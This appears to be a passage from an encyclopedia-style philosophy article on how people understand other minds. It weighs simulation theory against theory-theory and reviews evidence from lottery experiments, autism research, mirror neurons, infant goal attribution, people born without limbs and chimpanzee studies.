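Gordon holds that I can simulate Tom without introspection, by imagining being Tom, as an actor becomes a character. Within the imagining, "I" refers to Tom, so I don't have to infer his state from mine. Gordon rejects the view that I imagine myself in Tom's position and then infer that he is in the state I would be in. To find out whether Tom believes that Fido enjoys watching television, I ask, still as Tom, whether Fido enjoys it. Gordon takes this from Gareth Evans, who pointed out that we find out whether we believe that Manchester is bigger than Sheffield by thinking about the two cities rather than by introspecting. Gordon adds that imagining being Tom already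 represents Tom's state of mind, usually without any judgement that uses the concept of belief. His observer needs a flexible imagination and the ability to think about the world from another point of view.

When the observer stops imagining that she is Tom, however, she may have to say something about him in her own voice, and what she asserted in character doesn't do this. Perner (1994), in *The Necessity and Impossibility of Simulation*, credits this point to Heal and adds another. Tom might believe that Fido enjoys television, or he might only be pretending that Fido does. An observer who imagines being Tom imagines much the same thing in both cases, so she has to decide beforehand which attitude she is simulating. To do that, she needs to know how belief differs from pretence.

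Carruthers objects that even if we learn what we believe by considering the facts, it is hard to see how we could learn our own goals, decisions or intentions this way. Gordon's example of the footsteps suggests that we instead learn what we intend by considering what to do. He asks himself what to do about the noise and declares, "I shall now call the police." This works for an intention formed on the spot, but less well for a man who decided years ago to retire to the coast. If he considers afresh whether to retire there, he reopens the question and may change his mind, whereas we wanted to know what he had already decided.

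Heal's account requires the least of the observer. She calls the central process co-cognition, which means thinking about the same subject matter as the other person. An observer who wants to know what an investor will conclude about bond prices should therefore think about bond prices. Perner quotes similar advice from a chess master, that a player should forget about the opponent and attend to the position on the board. Heal grants that we also have general notions such as belief and desire, and know that beliefs and desires tend to lead to action, but she denies that we have a theory for predicting which action particular beliefs and desires will lead to. She also limits the method to rational changes of mind. To predict how a drug will affect somebody's thoughts, an observer needs information about the drug.

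Heal's observer may not need to be able to intend anything. She must reason about how to get a beer or win a bishop, but she need not be committed to getting either. To show that a definition of simulation should not mention mechanisms, Heal imagined a mind with two decision-making mechanisms that follow the same principles, one working on real beliefs and desires and the other only on imagined ones. If Heal is right about the definition, a being with only the second mechanism could simulate Frank's decision without ever making one of its own. It could not do so if simulation has to be reuse, because its mechanism would have no original use.

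Heal would probably deny that there could be such a being. She holds that belief and desire require each other, since part of believing that something is so is ceasing to try to bring it about. A being that never acted for a purpose would then have no beliefs. If this argument works, purposive action is necessary for understanding a mind only because it is necessary for having one.

### Can one think about thoughts without thinking about their objects?

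Heal thinks that we understand others' thoughts by thinking about what those thoughts are about, and that this claim is mainly a matter for philosophical argument rather than experiment. She compares it with thinking about possibilities. If people expect wet streets when they believe it is raining, they will probably also conclude that the streets would be wet when they wonder what would happen if it rained. Otherwise we would have no grounds for saying that they were wondering about rain. Nobody supposes that people have one theory about what is actual and another about what is possible, and finding that different parts of the brain were active in the two cases would not show that they do. The ability to think about possibilities extends the ability to think about the world, and Heal suggests that the ability to think about other people's thoughts extends it in another direction.

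Heal's main reason is that what a thought represents determines both which thought it is and how it affects other thoughts. Someone who believes that the last ferry has gone may look for a hotel, ring a cousin or sit down and cry, and an observer needs to know something about ferries, hotels and cousins to work out which. A theory that could replace this knowledge would have to specify which of the countless things a person knows are relevant to each step of her reasoning. People who study inference have found this extremely hard. Yet Heal remarks that theory-theorists must suppose we all tacitly learned how to do it in early childhood. She offers this as a reason to take her view seriously, not as a proof.

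Nichols and Stich (1998), in *Rethinking Co-cognition*, reply to a later version of her claim, that in "usual and central cases" thinking about others' thoughts requires co-cognition. They object that the claim is either false or something everyone already accepts. Against the reading that we need a real grasp of the subject matter, they describe Jack, an atheist who knows nothing about Pam's New Age religion. He hears that Pam believes Sam's karma "has been prigilated to his nsisim", along with two more beliefs of this kind, and he cannot say whether she thinks Sam will lose his "Clear". After hearing four more of her beliefs, about how such things are connected, he works out that she does. The sentences are still nonsense to him, so he had needed only more information about Pam's beliefs and could do without a grasp of their subject matter.

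Heal answered that Jack does share something with Pam, since he understands words like "when" and "unless" and so grasps the logical form of her thoughts. Nichols and Stich therefore describe another believer, Cam, whose logical words Jack doesn't understand either. Jack learns that when members of Cam's sect have believed something of the form "p * q" for more than three days, they come to believe "%q". Cam has believed something of the form "p * q" for weeks, so Jack can write down the sentence that expresses Cam's further belief, though he doesn't understand any of its words.

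Nichols and Stich agree with Heal if she means only that we usually rely on co-cognition and could not manage without it. They say that nobody ever denied this, and they had already written that the obvious way to predict a colleague's answer to a sum is to do the sum.

The two religious examples seem to show that an observer can predict some thoughts without being able to think them. It is much less clear that Jack understands what Cam believes, since he could only read out the sentence if asked. He succeeds because somebody has given him every connection he needs, which nobody could do for the woman who has missed her ferry. So even the claim that Nichols and Stich find banal implies that most of what an observer uses to predict other people is knowledge of the world, which she could have without ever having studied minds.

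### Is simulation a theory in disguise?

Daniel Dennett argued in 1987 that simulation theory collapses into theory-theory. If he pretends to be a suspension bridge and wonders what he will do when the wind blows, what he imagines depends on how much physics he knows. He saw no reason why pretending to have somebody else's beliefs should be different. His own intentional stance has faced the opposite charge, that it is disguised simulation.

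Goldman and Heal replied that an observer needs a theory to simulate something very different from herself, such as a bridge, but can simulate another person by letting a similar process run in her own mind. Frank Jackson objected that she must then be assuming that people are psychologically similar, which is itself a piece of theory. But the method can depend on this similarity without the observer knowing about it. The encyclopedia gives the example of salt, which dissolves because of its molecular structure, whether or not anyone knows the chemistry.

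Davies found a subtler threat. On his account, a person tacitly knows a theory if, for each of its principles, something in her causes the transitions in thought that the principle would justify. Suppose the observer outside the café imagines "I want a beer" and "I believe they sell it here", then moves to "I intend to go in". These thoughts are about mental states, so the steps between them could match the steps of a derivation in a psychological theory. She would then count as tacitly knowing that theory.

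Davies's remedy is for the person simulating to imagine wanting the beer, rather than imagine *that* she wants it. She then simply pretends to believe that the café sells beer. Whatever takes her from one thought about beer to another does not embody a principle about minds.

Heal doesn't think this is enough. Unless the observer forgets who is who, she still moves from the thought that Frank wants a beer to the thought that Frank intends to go in, whatever happens in between. Heal imagines a person who can unhook her own heart, feed it pretend inputs and use it to predict how fast other people's hearts will beat after three flights of stairs. The size of her heart and the resilience of its muscle each affect a group of her predictions, just as an axiom in a theory of hearts would. By Davies's definition, she has a tacit theory of hearts merely because she can use her own heart in this way.

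Stich and Nichols proposed that something counts as a theory only if it is stored outside the system we use for our own practical reasoning. Heal points out that, by this definition, a person who carried a spare mind for experiments would have a theory, while a person who used her only mind would not. It is hard to see why this difference should matter much to philosophers. Heal prefers to ask how our abilities are related rather than what mechanisms underlie them. If thinking about thoughts is an extension of thinking about their objects, no definition of tacit knowledge can make it a separate ability. She also doubts that human beings could know any theory of thinking detailed enough to give particular predictions.

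The heart example is useful even to someone who doesn't care what counts as a theory. The person who consults her own heart can predict other people's because she is the same kind of creature as they are. A machine with no heart could make the same predictions from a cardiology textbook. If both have a "theory of hearts", then saying that we understand one another through a theory leaves open whether an observer must be like the target.

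### Predictions that go wrong

In 1992 Stich and Nichols proposed a way to test simulation theory. An observer who relies on a theory will make mistakes wherever the theory is wrong or incomplete, but one who simulates uses the very process she is trying to predict, so she should get the right answer even if she has never heard of the psychological fact that explains it. If people make systematic mistakes because they are ignorant of psychology, they are probably not simulating.

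Their best-known example comes from the psychologist Ellen Langer, who reported in 1975 on the sale of one-dollar lottery tickets to office workers. Some workers chose their own ticket, and others took the one they were handed. When asked later how much they would sell it for, those who had chosen wanted $8.67 on average, and the others wanted $1.96. People who hear about the experiment do not usually expect such a difference, but if they were simulating the office workers, their own decision-making ought to have led them to predict it.

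Simulationists reply that people may have started from the wrong pretend inputs. Someone who only reads about the experiment has not looked through the tickets herself, and she may fail to imagine what makes a ticket hard to part with after choosing it. She could then predict the wrong price even if her decision-making works perfectly. Perner reports that Stich and Nichols accepted this as a possible explanation. It is reasonable, but simulationists can use it to explain away any mistake unless they can say in advance which inputs people will get wrong.

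Anton Kühberger, Perner and colleagues had trouble reproducing Langer's result in 1995. Nichols, Stich and Alan Leslie answered them the same year, and Nichols and Stich still maintained in 1998 that their experiments challenged simulation theory. Heal responded by restricting the theory to rational processes. Asking more than four times as much for a ticket because one picked it oneself hardly seems rational, so the restricted theory would not cover this case. Nichols and Stich object that, by any ordinary standard of rationality, the restriction does not separate the predictions people get right from those they get wrong.

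Perner and Deborrah Howes designed an experiment with children to avoid the reply about wrong inputs. John puts some chocolates on the top shelf and leaves, and somebody moves them to the bottom shelf. Children of five and six could say where John thinks the chocolates are. But many said that John would answer no if asked whether he knew where the chocolates were. They evidently had the right inputs, since they knew what he believed. If they had been simulating him, they should have realised that he would say yes.

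Davies suspected that the wording made one question harder. That question asked the child to imagine going over to the park and talking to John, which might make it difficult to imagine being him. Perner then tested 30 children aged between four years eight months and five years five months, wording the questions alike and showing the possible answers on picture cards. Of these children, 70% correctly said where John would say the chocolates were, but only 33% correctly said that he would claim to know. Thirteen children got only the question about the place right, and two got only the question about knowing right.

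This looks like good evidence that most of these children were not simulating John when they answered the question about knowing, though it does not show that they never simulate. Perner thinks we almost have to simulate to work out what follows from somebody's beliefs. If Sven believes that all Italians like pasta and hears that Maria is Italian, we draw the conclusion ourselves and attribute it to him. Perner thinks simulation is much less useful for finding out a person's attitude, such as whether he knows something or is guessing. If he is right, simulation may also be a poor way to tell whether a man intends to retire to the coast or only likes the idea.

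Other mistakes seem to be evidence for simulation. People tend to assume that others share their knowledge, as one would expect if they simulate others and often fail to set that knowledge aside. But Nichols and Stich suggest that people who use a tacit theory also attribute their own beliefs to others unless they have a reason not to. If so, they would make the same mistakes.

### Do similar minds read each other better?

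If simulation works because people reason alike, it should work best between people who are most alike. Nichols and Stich give the example of Pam and Sam, who share a false religion. Each can predict what the other will conclude about karma, even though both are wrong. One might then expect people who think differently to misread each other, even if neither is bad at understanding people in general.

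Psychologists long explained autistic people's social difficulties as a deficit in mindreading. In 2012 Damian Milton, an autistic researcher, argued that autistic and non-autistic people find each other hard to understand because they differ in their experience and in how they communicate. He called this the double empathy problem.

Catherine Crompton and colleagues tested the idea in 2020 with a diffusion chain, in which one person hears a story and retells it to a second, who retells it to a third, and so on. According to *Investigating Markers of Rapport in Autistic and Nonautistic Interactions*, which reanalysed the conversations, 72 adults took part, with 24 each in autistic, non-autistic and mixed chains. The autistic chains passed on the story as well as the non-autistic ones. The mixed chains lost more of it, and people in them felt less rapport.

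A much larger study did not reproduce the difference. Crompton, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people*, tested 311 people in Edinburgh, Nottingham and Dallas, in chains of six. Each chain passed on a fictional story and a factual one, and each retelling was scored out of 30. Scores fell steeply along every kind of chain, but the mixed chains did no worse than the others. For the fictional story, the results were about 8 times as likely if the type of chain made no difference as if it did, and for the factual story they were 125 times as likely. The only sign of a difference, a weak one that nobody had predicted, was that autistic chains lost details of the fictional story slightly faster than non-autistic chains did.

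Participants also rated their rapport with each partner from 0 to 500. People telling the story in non-autistic chains gave ratings about 36 points higher than those in mixed chains and 33 points higher than those in autistic chains. Crompton and colleagues say that people preferred learning from someone of the same neurotype (autistic or non-autistic). Their figures support this only for non-autistic people, because listeners in autistic chains gave almost the same ratings as listeners in mixed ones.

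Crompton and colleagues suggest that the new sample was more varied in age, gender and ethnicity, which may have hidden any effect of being autistic or not. That is possible, but the simplest reading is that the effect in the smaller study was due to chance or to something particular to that study. Neither study tested mindreading very directly. Someone with a good memory and a partner who speaks clearly can retell a story accurately without being able to tell what her partner intends.

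Crompton and colleagues review more direct evidence. Non-autistic people have trouble identifying autistic people's facial expressions and mental states. In experiments on predicting actions, autistic and non-autistic observers each did better with the actions of their own group. A theory-theorist can easily explain the non-autistic observers' results, since they have mostly had non-autistic people to learn from. But most autistic people have also spent their lives among non-autistic people, so a theory learned by watching others should have helped them more with non-autistic actions. They did better with autistic actions, which suggests that they were drawing on how they themselves move.

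## Reading actions with one's own motor system

An observer might interpret an action by drawing on how she herself moves, without re-creating anybody's reasoning. Suppose she sees a colleague's hand approach a mug, fingers curved and thumb apart. According to the direct-matching hypothesis, proposed by the neuroscientist Giacomo Rizzolatti and his colleagues, this sight activates her own motor programme for the movement, the stored commands her muscles would need to make it. She doesn't make the movement, but she knows that she uses this programme to pick things up, so she takes her colleague to be picking up the mug. Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2023), in *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*, divide the process into two steps, in which the observer's brain translates the movement into motor commands and then retrieves what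 those commands usually achieve.

This requires less thought than simulating a decision, since the observer needs neither to pretend she wants coffee nor to have a concept of wanting. But she needs a body like her colleague's and must have performed the action herself. If direct matching were the only way to recognise a goal, a being that had never acted could not recognise one, and Gauld and Shotter would be right at least about goals.

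### Mirror neurons

The hypothesis came from work on macaque monkeys. In the early 1990s, Rizzolatti's group in Parma recorded from single neurons in the premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements. Some neurons that fired when a monkey grasped food also fired when it watched an experimenter do so. These "mirror neurons" generally did not respond to the food alone or to a hand that mimed a grasp. Maria Alessandra Umiltà and colleagues later hid the end of the reach behind a screen. About half of the neurons they tested still fired if the monkey had first seen food behind the screen. In 2005 Leonardo Fogassi and colleagues described neurons in the parietal cortex that fired at different rates depending on whether the monkey grasped food to eat it or to put it in a container. Many showed the same pattern when the monkey only watched these actions.

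Vittorio Gallese, who helped discover mirror neurons, and Alvin Goldman argued in 1998 that these neurons might be a primitive form of simulation, or its evolutionary precursor. They suggested that a monkey watching a grasp enters a state like the one in which it would plan to grasp, though it normally does not act on the plan. Because seeing the action produces the matching plan, the observer may not have to guess at possible desires, as the woman watching Frank outside the café did. But Csibra and Gergely (2007), in *‘Obsessed with goals’*, also attribute to Gallese and Goldman a slower procedure that tests possible goals by the same kind of trial and error.

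Gregory Hickok, who studies the neuroscience of language, objected in 2009 that nobody had shown monkeys need mirror neurons to understand the actions they see. The neurons might instead help a monkey select a response. Hickok also pointed to people who can no longer produce certain actions or speech sounds after brain damage but still recognise them. Vannuscorps and Caramazza describe a patient, J.R., who gradually lost tissue in brain areas that control movement. His own actions got worse over three years, but he still recognised other people's actions as quickly and accurately as healthy people did. Other patients lose the ability both to produce and to recognise actions, which Rizzolatti's group has taken as strong evidence for direct matching. However, these patients' brain damage usually extends beyond the motor system, and many also have trouble with attention or with judging where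 things are.

### Whether the goal comes before the programme

Gergely Csibra raised a more basic difficulty. If mirror neurons closely copied an observed movement, they would represent how the hand was moving, which the observer can already see, and she would still have to work out the goal. If they respond to the goal instead, some other process may have identified it first. The monkeys in Umiltà's experiment already knew whether there was food behind the screen, and those in Fogassi's could see whether there was a container. Csibra suggested that we identify the goal by other means and then use our motor system to work out how we would reach it, which lets us anticipate the next movement. For example, once the observer thinks her colleague is going to drink, she expects him to lift the mug, and she quickly notices if he slides it away from his laptop instead.

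Victoria Southgate and Katarina Begus tested this with nine-month-olds in *Motor Activation During the Prediction of Nonexecutable Actions in Infants* (2013), using scalp electrodes to measure activity in the sensorimotor cortex. The infants' motor systems became active whenever the context suggested that an action was about to happen, even one they could not perform. They had no motor programme for such an action, so they cannot have found its goal by matching. Csibra's account explains this better than direct matching does, although it leaves open what happens when an infant watches something she can do.

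Even if direct matching works, it might reveal that someone is grasping, pumping or cutting, but not what further end they have committed themselves to. The two men at Anscombe's pump make the same movements, so an observer who matched them to her own programme for pumping would get the same result for both. Pierre Jacob and Marc Jeannerod made this point in 2005 by imagining a Dr Jekyll who operates on people to cure them and a Mr Hyde who makes the same cuts because he enjoys hurting them.

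### Woodward's test and the sticky mittens

If people learn to recognise goals by acting, infants should not recognise the goal of an action until they can perform it. Amanda Woodward published the standard test of goal attribution in 1998. An infant watches a person reach repeatedly for one of two toys, such as a bear rather than a ball, until the infant loses interest. The toys then swap places, and the person reaches either along the old path, which now leads to the ball, or along a new path to the bear. Woodward's six- and nine-month-olds looked longer when the person reached for the ball, so they seem to have cared more about which toy the person reached for than about where the hand went. Six-month-olds did not show this pattern when an inanimate object made a similar movement.

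Looking times can be interpreted in more than one way. In *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024) combined 76 studies of 1,899 infants aged between three and twelve months, and concluded that infants respond both to things that look new and to things that are conceptually new. Woodward's design deals with part of this problem, because the infants looked less at the reach with the new path. Still, a longer look at the ball shows at most that the infant had linked the person's reaching with the bear, not that the infant thought the person wanted it.

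Three-month-olds look equally at the two reaches. They cannot yet reach for and grasp things, which infants usually begin to do between four and six months. In 2005 Jessica Sommerville, Woodward and Amy Needham gave three-month-olds some of this experience early by putting Velcro-covered mittens on their hands, so that a toy would stick when they swatted it. *The sticky mittens paradigm* (van den Berg and Gredebäck, 2020) reports that the training lasted 200 seconds, and that half of the infants had it before Woodward's test and half afterwards. Only the infants who trained before the test looked longer when the person reached for the other toy.

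Sarah Gerson and Woodward repeated the experiment in 2014 with 72 three-month-olds. One group of 24 used the mittens, another watched somebody else use them, and a third did neither. Only the infants who had used the mittens distinguished between the reaches, so seeing toys being picked up did not explain the difference on its own. But when Gerson and Woodward trained 30 infants and tested them with different toys, the infants did not distinguish between the reaches. Trained infants also seem to make the distinction only when the actor wears the same kind of mittens.

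In other ways, the infants seem to learn more than their training covered. In 2013 Amy Skerry, Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke showed mittens-trained infants a person reaching over a barrier. After the experimenters removed the barrier, the infants looked longer if the person still reached in an arc than if she reached straight for the object. Their training had not involved a barrier. A learned programme for swatting with mittens would explain why the infants didn't transfer their learning to new toys, but not why they were sensitive to unnecessary detours.

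It is also doubtful whether the mittens teach infants to reach. Van den Berg and Gredebäck reviewed 17 studies and found a weak and inconsistent effect on infants' own reaching and grasping, but a much more reliable effect on how they perceived other people's actions. They counted six independent samples in support of the second effect, though one comes from experiments without sticky mittens. *A Pre‐registered sticky mittens study* (van den Berg, Libertus and colleagues, 2022) then tested 96 three-month-olds in Sweden, some of whom trained daily for two weeks, and found that training did not improve their reaching. If mittens changed infants' perception by giving them a motor programme for reaching, we would expect clearer effects on reaching.

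### Infants who cannot yet reach

Liu, Brooks and Spelke (2019), in *Origins of the concepts cause, cost, and goal in prereaching infants*, asked what infants understand without training. They tested 152 three-month-olds in five experiments. The infants watched a person reach over a barrier to a ball. Then, with the barrier gone, they saw her reach either straight for the ball or in the same arc as before. An infant who had seen the arc as a way of getting to the ball should find the arc odd when nothing is in the way.

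When a gloved hand picked up the ball, 20 infants looked at the direct reach and the arcing reach for about the same time. When the hand was bare, another 20 looked slightly longer at the arcing reach. Liu and colleagues then had the person touch the ball with her gloved fingertips, which made it light up. Infants looked at the arcing reach for 15.4 seconds on average and at the direct reach for 12.4. If the barrier had stood behind the ball, where it was not in her way, they looked slightly longer at the direct reach. They had no preference if her fingers stopped two centimetres short and the ball lit up half a second later. In a replication with 52 new infants, those who saw the ball light up on contact looked at the arcing reach for 12.2 seconds and at the direct reach for 7.8. Again, those who saw her fingers stop short and the ball light up after a delay had no preference.

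These infants seem to have treated reaching as a way to change something, although they could not reach for things themselves. This suggests another explanation of the mittens' effect. When a toy sticks to an infant's hand, she sees that touching the toy affects it, and she may then look for the same effect when other people reach. Liu and colleagues point out that the infants could have learned about reaching by watching people during their first three months. They also concede that an infant might notice only that something has disappeared from a familiar path, without judging that the arc takes unnecessary effort.

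In *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, Woo, Liu and Spelke (2023) identified an ambiguity in Woodward's test. Before the toys change places, the person always reaches for the same toy in the same place, so her goal could be the toy or the place. Older infants may assume that people reach for particular things, while three-month-olds do not. In the first experiment, 20 three-month-olds saw the ambiguous version and looked equally long at each reach (22.0 seconds). Another 24 saw a person reach for one toy wherever it was, and looked longer when he switched to a different toy (13.2 seconds against 9.5). A further 24 saw him reach to one place whatever was there, and looked longer when he reached somewhere else (13.2 seconds against 7.3). Infants did not infer a goal when his hand merely fell on the toy.

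So three-month-olds can learn that a particular person is reaching for a toy, if what they see rules out a place as his goal. They learn equally well that he is reaching for a place. They probably don't learn either goal from a motor programme, since they don't have one for this kind of reach.

Liu and Almeida (2022), in *Knowing before doing*, reanalysed data from 650 infants in eight papers. Clear evidence about the person's goal and a visible effect on contact made the most difference to infants' responses. *Supplemental Materials for the manuscript Knowing before doing* reports two Bayesian models of Woodward's test. In the better-fitting one, the odds were about 42 to 1 that clear evidence about the goal increased infants' responses, and about 5 to 1 that mittens training did. The supplement also shows that only 60 of the 386 infants who took a version of Woodward's test saw clear evidence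 about the goal, 48 of them in Woo's experiments. This and the absence of the original mittens data somewhat weaken the comparison. The results favour Liu and Almeida's explanation, but they do not show that acting has no effect.

There is more evidence for such an effect in older infants. In a study of 80 infants, reported in *Infant action understanding*, Chung, Filippi and Woodward (2024) trained nine-month-olds to use a tool. The training improved their understanding of another person's action, particularly if they had started with poorer skills of this kind. Practice could help by giving infants a motor programme, but also by showing them how the tool works.

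Ní Choisdealbha and Meltzoff (2026), in *Exploring 12‐Month‐Old Infants’ Processing of Other People’s Manual Actions*, tried to separate these explanations by restricting infants' hands while they watched an adult reach. The adult reached towards a large and a small object with her hand already shaped to grasp one of them. Each of the 48 twelve-month-olds watched both with free hands and with tape and mittens that stopped them from forming a grip. The restraint reduced looking time to the object that fitted the adult's grip more in infants with better fine motor skills (p = 0.017 for the interaction). This is some of the best evidence that infants use their own motor programmes to interpret a grasp, but it is a single result, and skilled infants may have been more bothered by having their fingers taped.

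All the infants in this work already have goals of their own. Three-month-olds look for things and bat at them, and van den Berg and Gredebäck cite evidence that even 22-week-old fetuses move a hand differently depending on where it is going. The experiments therefore test whether infants need to be able to reach and grasp to understand other people's actions, and that ability is much more specific than a first-person capacity to intend.

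### Unfinished acts and the "like me" account

*Understanding the Intentions of Others* (Meltzoff, 1995) reports that 18-month-olds did what an adult had tried and failed to do. The experiment had 40 children in four groups, and each child saw five unfamiliar objects, including a dumbbell that could be pulled apart and a cylinder that could hold a string of beads. One group watched the adult succeed with each object. Another watched him fail three times, with his hand slipping off the dumbbell or the beads landing outside the cylinder. His face showed no disappointment. The other two groups saw him handle the objects in some other way or saw no demonstration.

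The children who had seen only failures completed the intended act in 80% of trials, compared with 76% for those who had seen the act succeed. The other two groups did so in 20% and 24%. The dumbbell had never come even partly apart, so the children weren't just finishing a partly completed action. They usually succeeded without trial and error, taking about five seconds after touching an object.

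Meltzoff then built a device with two mechanical arms, which held the dumbbell in pincers. One arm pulled outwards until its pincers slipped off the end, much as the adult's fingers had. Another 60 children watched either this device or a person. Of those who saw the person, 60% pulled the dumbbell apart, but only 10% of those who saw the device did.

Direct matching could explain the difference, since pincers are not much like a child's hand, but so could a belief that people try to do things and machines don't, however the child acquired it. The failed attempts are also a problem for the simplest version of direct matching, because a child who merely copied the adult's movement would let her hand slip off the dumbbell. Children in another group copied pointless movements, such as pushing the ends of the dumbbell inwards, so we can't assume that 18-month-olds ignore an adult's hand movements.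 The children who worked out the intended act must have used something besides the movement, perhaps the adult's evident effort or the shape of the object.

According to Meltzoff's "like me" hypothesis, infants can recognise from early on that other people's actions match their own. They learn from their own actions what it is like to want something and struggle to get it, and they project this experience onto people who act as they do. This is close to the traditional argument from analogy, except that an infant does not have to state the argument. The hypothesis would explain why children treated the person and the device so differently.

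The account faces difficulties over when the matching begins and which agents it covers. Meltzoff traces the matching back to birth, relying partly on his 1977 report with Keith Moore that newborns imitate facial gestures. Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues tested 106 infants repeatedly during their first nine weeks and found no sign of such imitation, though Meltzoff and others dispute their methods. Csibra and Gergely cite experiments in which infants attribute goals to robots and even geometric shapes, which don't closely resemble infants. Woo and colleagues add that an infant who experiences only sights, sounds and the feel of her own movements would first have to discover that she has goals herself. Gauld and Shotter would reply that she knows this by acting, without having to discover it, but they would then be assuming the special knowledge that the infant research might have helped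 to explain.

The "like me" account does not depend on direct matching. An infant who has struggled with a lid may recognise somebody else's struggle with one because she remembers how lids behave, or what she saw her own hands do. Ni Choisdealbha and Meltzoff (2025), in *Advances in understanding the perception-production link*, conclude that experience of acting influences how infants perceive actions, but that infants need not activate a motor programme each time they watch an action.

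### People born without arms or hands

Adults born without hands provide a more direct test. They cannot have learned motor programmes for playing the guitar by hand, and there is evidence that the motor cortex does not represent limbs missing from birth. If observers recognise hand actions by activating such programmes, these adults should find hand actions difficult to recognise.

Vannuscorps and Caramazza had earlier studied five people born without typical upper limbs, and in 2023 they reported on eight. They showed these eight and 27 people with typical limbs silent clips of an actress miming 20 actions, such as playing the guitar or cutting with scissors. The first clip of each action lasted a third of a second, and each later one was slightly longer, up to about two and a half seconds. The eight needed a median of 4.3 clips to recognise an action, and the comparison group needed 4.7.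 The data were about six times as likely under the hypothesis that the eight did at least as well as the comparison group as under the hypothesis that they did worse.

In another task, the participants saw only 12 points of light moving with an actor's head and joints. The comparison group recognised a median of 14 of the 20 actions that depended on the arms. The seven participants with lower limbs recognised 10, though they did as well as the comparison group on the 20 actions that did not depend on the arms (18 against 17). The eighth participant, born without upper or lower limbs, did worse than the comparison group on both kinds. When Vannuscorps and Caramazza showed ordinary mimes of the same arm actions, both groups recognised more than 19 of the 20 on average.

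After the first five participants, Vannuscorps and Caramazza concluded that people could interpret even these sparse displays efficiently without motor simulation. They revised this view in 2023. They now think that vision is usually enough when an action is familiar and clearly visible, but that observers also use their own motor programmes when the action is hard to make out. For example, an observer might silently rehearse a puzzling movement to keep it in mind while working out what it is.

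One participant had normally working hands just below her shoulders, and some others had a few fingers, so they may have had some relevant motor programmes. But three had no part of either arm. Participants might also have learned to rely on vision more than most people do. Vannuscorps and Caramazza think this unlikely, partly because patients such as J.R., who lost their motor abilities as adults, can also recognise actions normally. They acknowledge that earlier tests of individual participants could have missed moderate deficits.

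Similarly, *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* reports that some people whose faces have been paralysed from birth recognise expressions as efficiently as other people do. By contrast, *Motor control drives visual bodily judgements* (Maimon-Mor, Schone and colleagues, 2020) reports that people born with one hand made more errors than two-handed people and amputees when judging whether a picture showed a left or a right hand. That task requires careful attention to the hand's position, and someone could be poor at it and still see that a hand is reaching for a mug.

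Together, these results rule out the claim that an observer must have a motor programme for a particular movement in order to recognise a familiar action in plain view. People with typical limbs may still use such programmes to recognise actions more quickly or with less effort. Recognising that someone is miming a guitarist is different from knowing what she intends, although Vannuscorps and Caramazza cite earlier work in which people born without upper limbs were also good at inferring an actor's state of mind from small details of movement.

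The results also leave open whether an observer must be able to act at all. When people born without upper limbs watch a hand action, brain areas that control their feet and mouths become active. Vannuscorps and Caramazza think this happens after the observers have recognised the action, when the brain retrieves their own way of doing the same thing. Even if that is right, these observers can still act. A woman born without hands may have cut bread with her feet, and she would know from her own experience what it is to intend to cut a slice.

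## Predicting behaviour from regularities alone

An observer can predict behaviour by remembering which movements and circumstances came before which outcomes, and expecting the same outcome when those cues recur. For example, having often watched other people cut bread may be enough for a woman born without hands to know what comes next when somebody picks up a loaf and a knife. The remembered link is a behaviour rule if it doesn't refer to any mental state. To learn such a rule, an observer needs a memory and some way of telling which situations are alike, but need not ever have intended anything.

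A dog might learn to predict walks from regularities alone. On fifty mornings its owner puts on her boots. On thirty of them she also takes the lead from its hook, and a walk always follows. On the other twenty she only takes out the rubbish. Since boots are followed by a walk only three times in five, the dog waits until it also sees the lead before running to the door. One day a neighbour arrives to walk the dog, wearing sandals and carrying a piece of rope. The dog has not learned to connect sandals or rope with walks, so it stays in its basket. A week later the owner puts on her boots and carries the muddy lead out to the garden tap. The dog runs to the door, but there is no walk. A person who understood what she was doing would have noticed the mud and expected her to wash the lead.

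Chimpanzees can avoid some mistakes of this kind. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* describes an experiment in which a man sat on a stool and gave a chimpanzee food. A second bucket, from which the chimpanzee had also been fed, stood some metres away. When the man got up and turned towards the bucket, chimpanzees usually rushed there ahead of him. They stayed where they were for longer if a walkie-talkie had just sounded from that direction, or if somebody had just thrown him a clipboard that landed short. He made the same movement each time, so a simple link between that movement and the bucket cannot explain the difference. The chimpanzees may have understood that he was going to fetch something. But they would have behaved the same way if they had only learned one more rule, that people walk over to things that have just made a noise or landed nearby.

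Extra rules can also explain many results with infants, such as their looking longer at an arcing reach when nothing is in the way. Schwier, van Maanen and colleagues (2006), in *Rational Imitation in 12-Month-Old Infants*, point out that infants in such experiments need only tell normal behaviour from abnormal, since people don't usually take roundabout routes. Uithol and Paulus (2014), in *What do infants understand of others’ action?*, argue that what psychologists call "action understanding" is a mixture of association and prediction mechanisms, which generally don't involve attributing intentions to anyone.

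### Povinelli and Vonk's problem

Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, argued that experiments of this type could never show that chimpanzees think about mental states. In their view, a chimpanzee that has seen others purse their lips and bristle can form a general category, "threat display", and expect a charge or a blow to follow, whether or not it also attributes mental states to them. Povinelli and Vonk called such categories behavioural abstractions and thought that humans probably rely on them for much of their social life too.

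In a well-known experiment by Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello, a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee waited on opposite sides of a room while an experimenter hid food in one of two cups. The subordinate, which got a head start, went for the food more often if the dominant had not watched, or had watched but then missed the food being moved. These results suggest that the subordinate worked out what its rival knew. Povinelli and Vonk replied that the subordinate could instead have used the rule that a rival will probably go after food if it was present and facing the food when the food went into its current cup, and probably won't otherwise.

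Their argument applies to any experiment in which the subject has to go by an observable cue. A chimpanzee cannot observe that its rival knows where the food is, so it has to infer this from something visible, such as the direction the rival was facing. If it can recognise that cue, it can also link the cue directly to what the rival does next. Better controls change the cue, but the subject can still link the new one directly to behaviour. In *Povinelli’s Problem and Introspection*, Roche gives the example of a child who predicts that her dog will run after a bone. She may judge that the dog sees the bone, because its eyes are open and nothing is in the way, and believe that it runs after bones it sees. But she would make the same prediction from the same observations if she simply believed that the dog runs after bones when its eyes are open and nothing is in the way.

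Povinelli and Vonk suggested that thinking about mental states may have evolved only in the human lineage, on top of an older ability to sort behaviour into categories. If so, humans and chimpanzees would behave alike in many ways, and humans would find it hard not to attribute thoughts to chimpanzees. This is only a possibility, but it would explain why a mentalistic interpretation of their behaviour might seem obvious even if it were false.

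### One hypothesis or many rules

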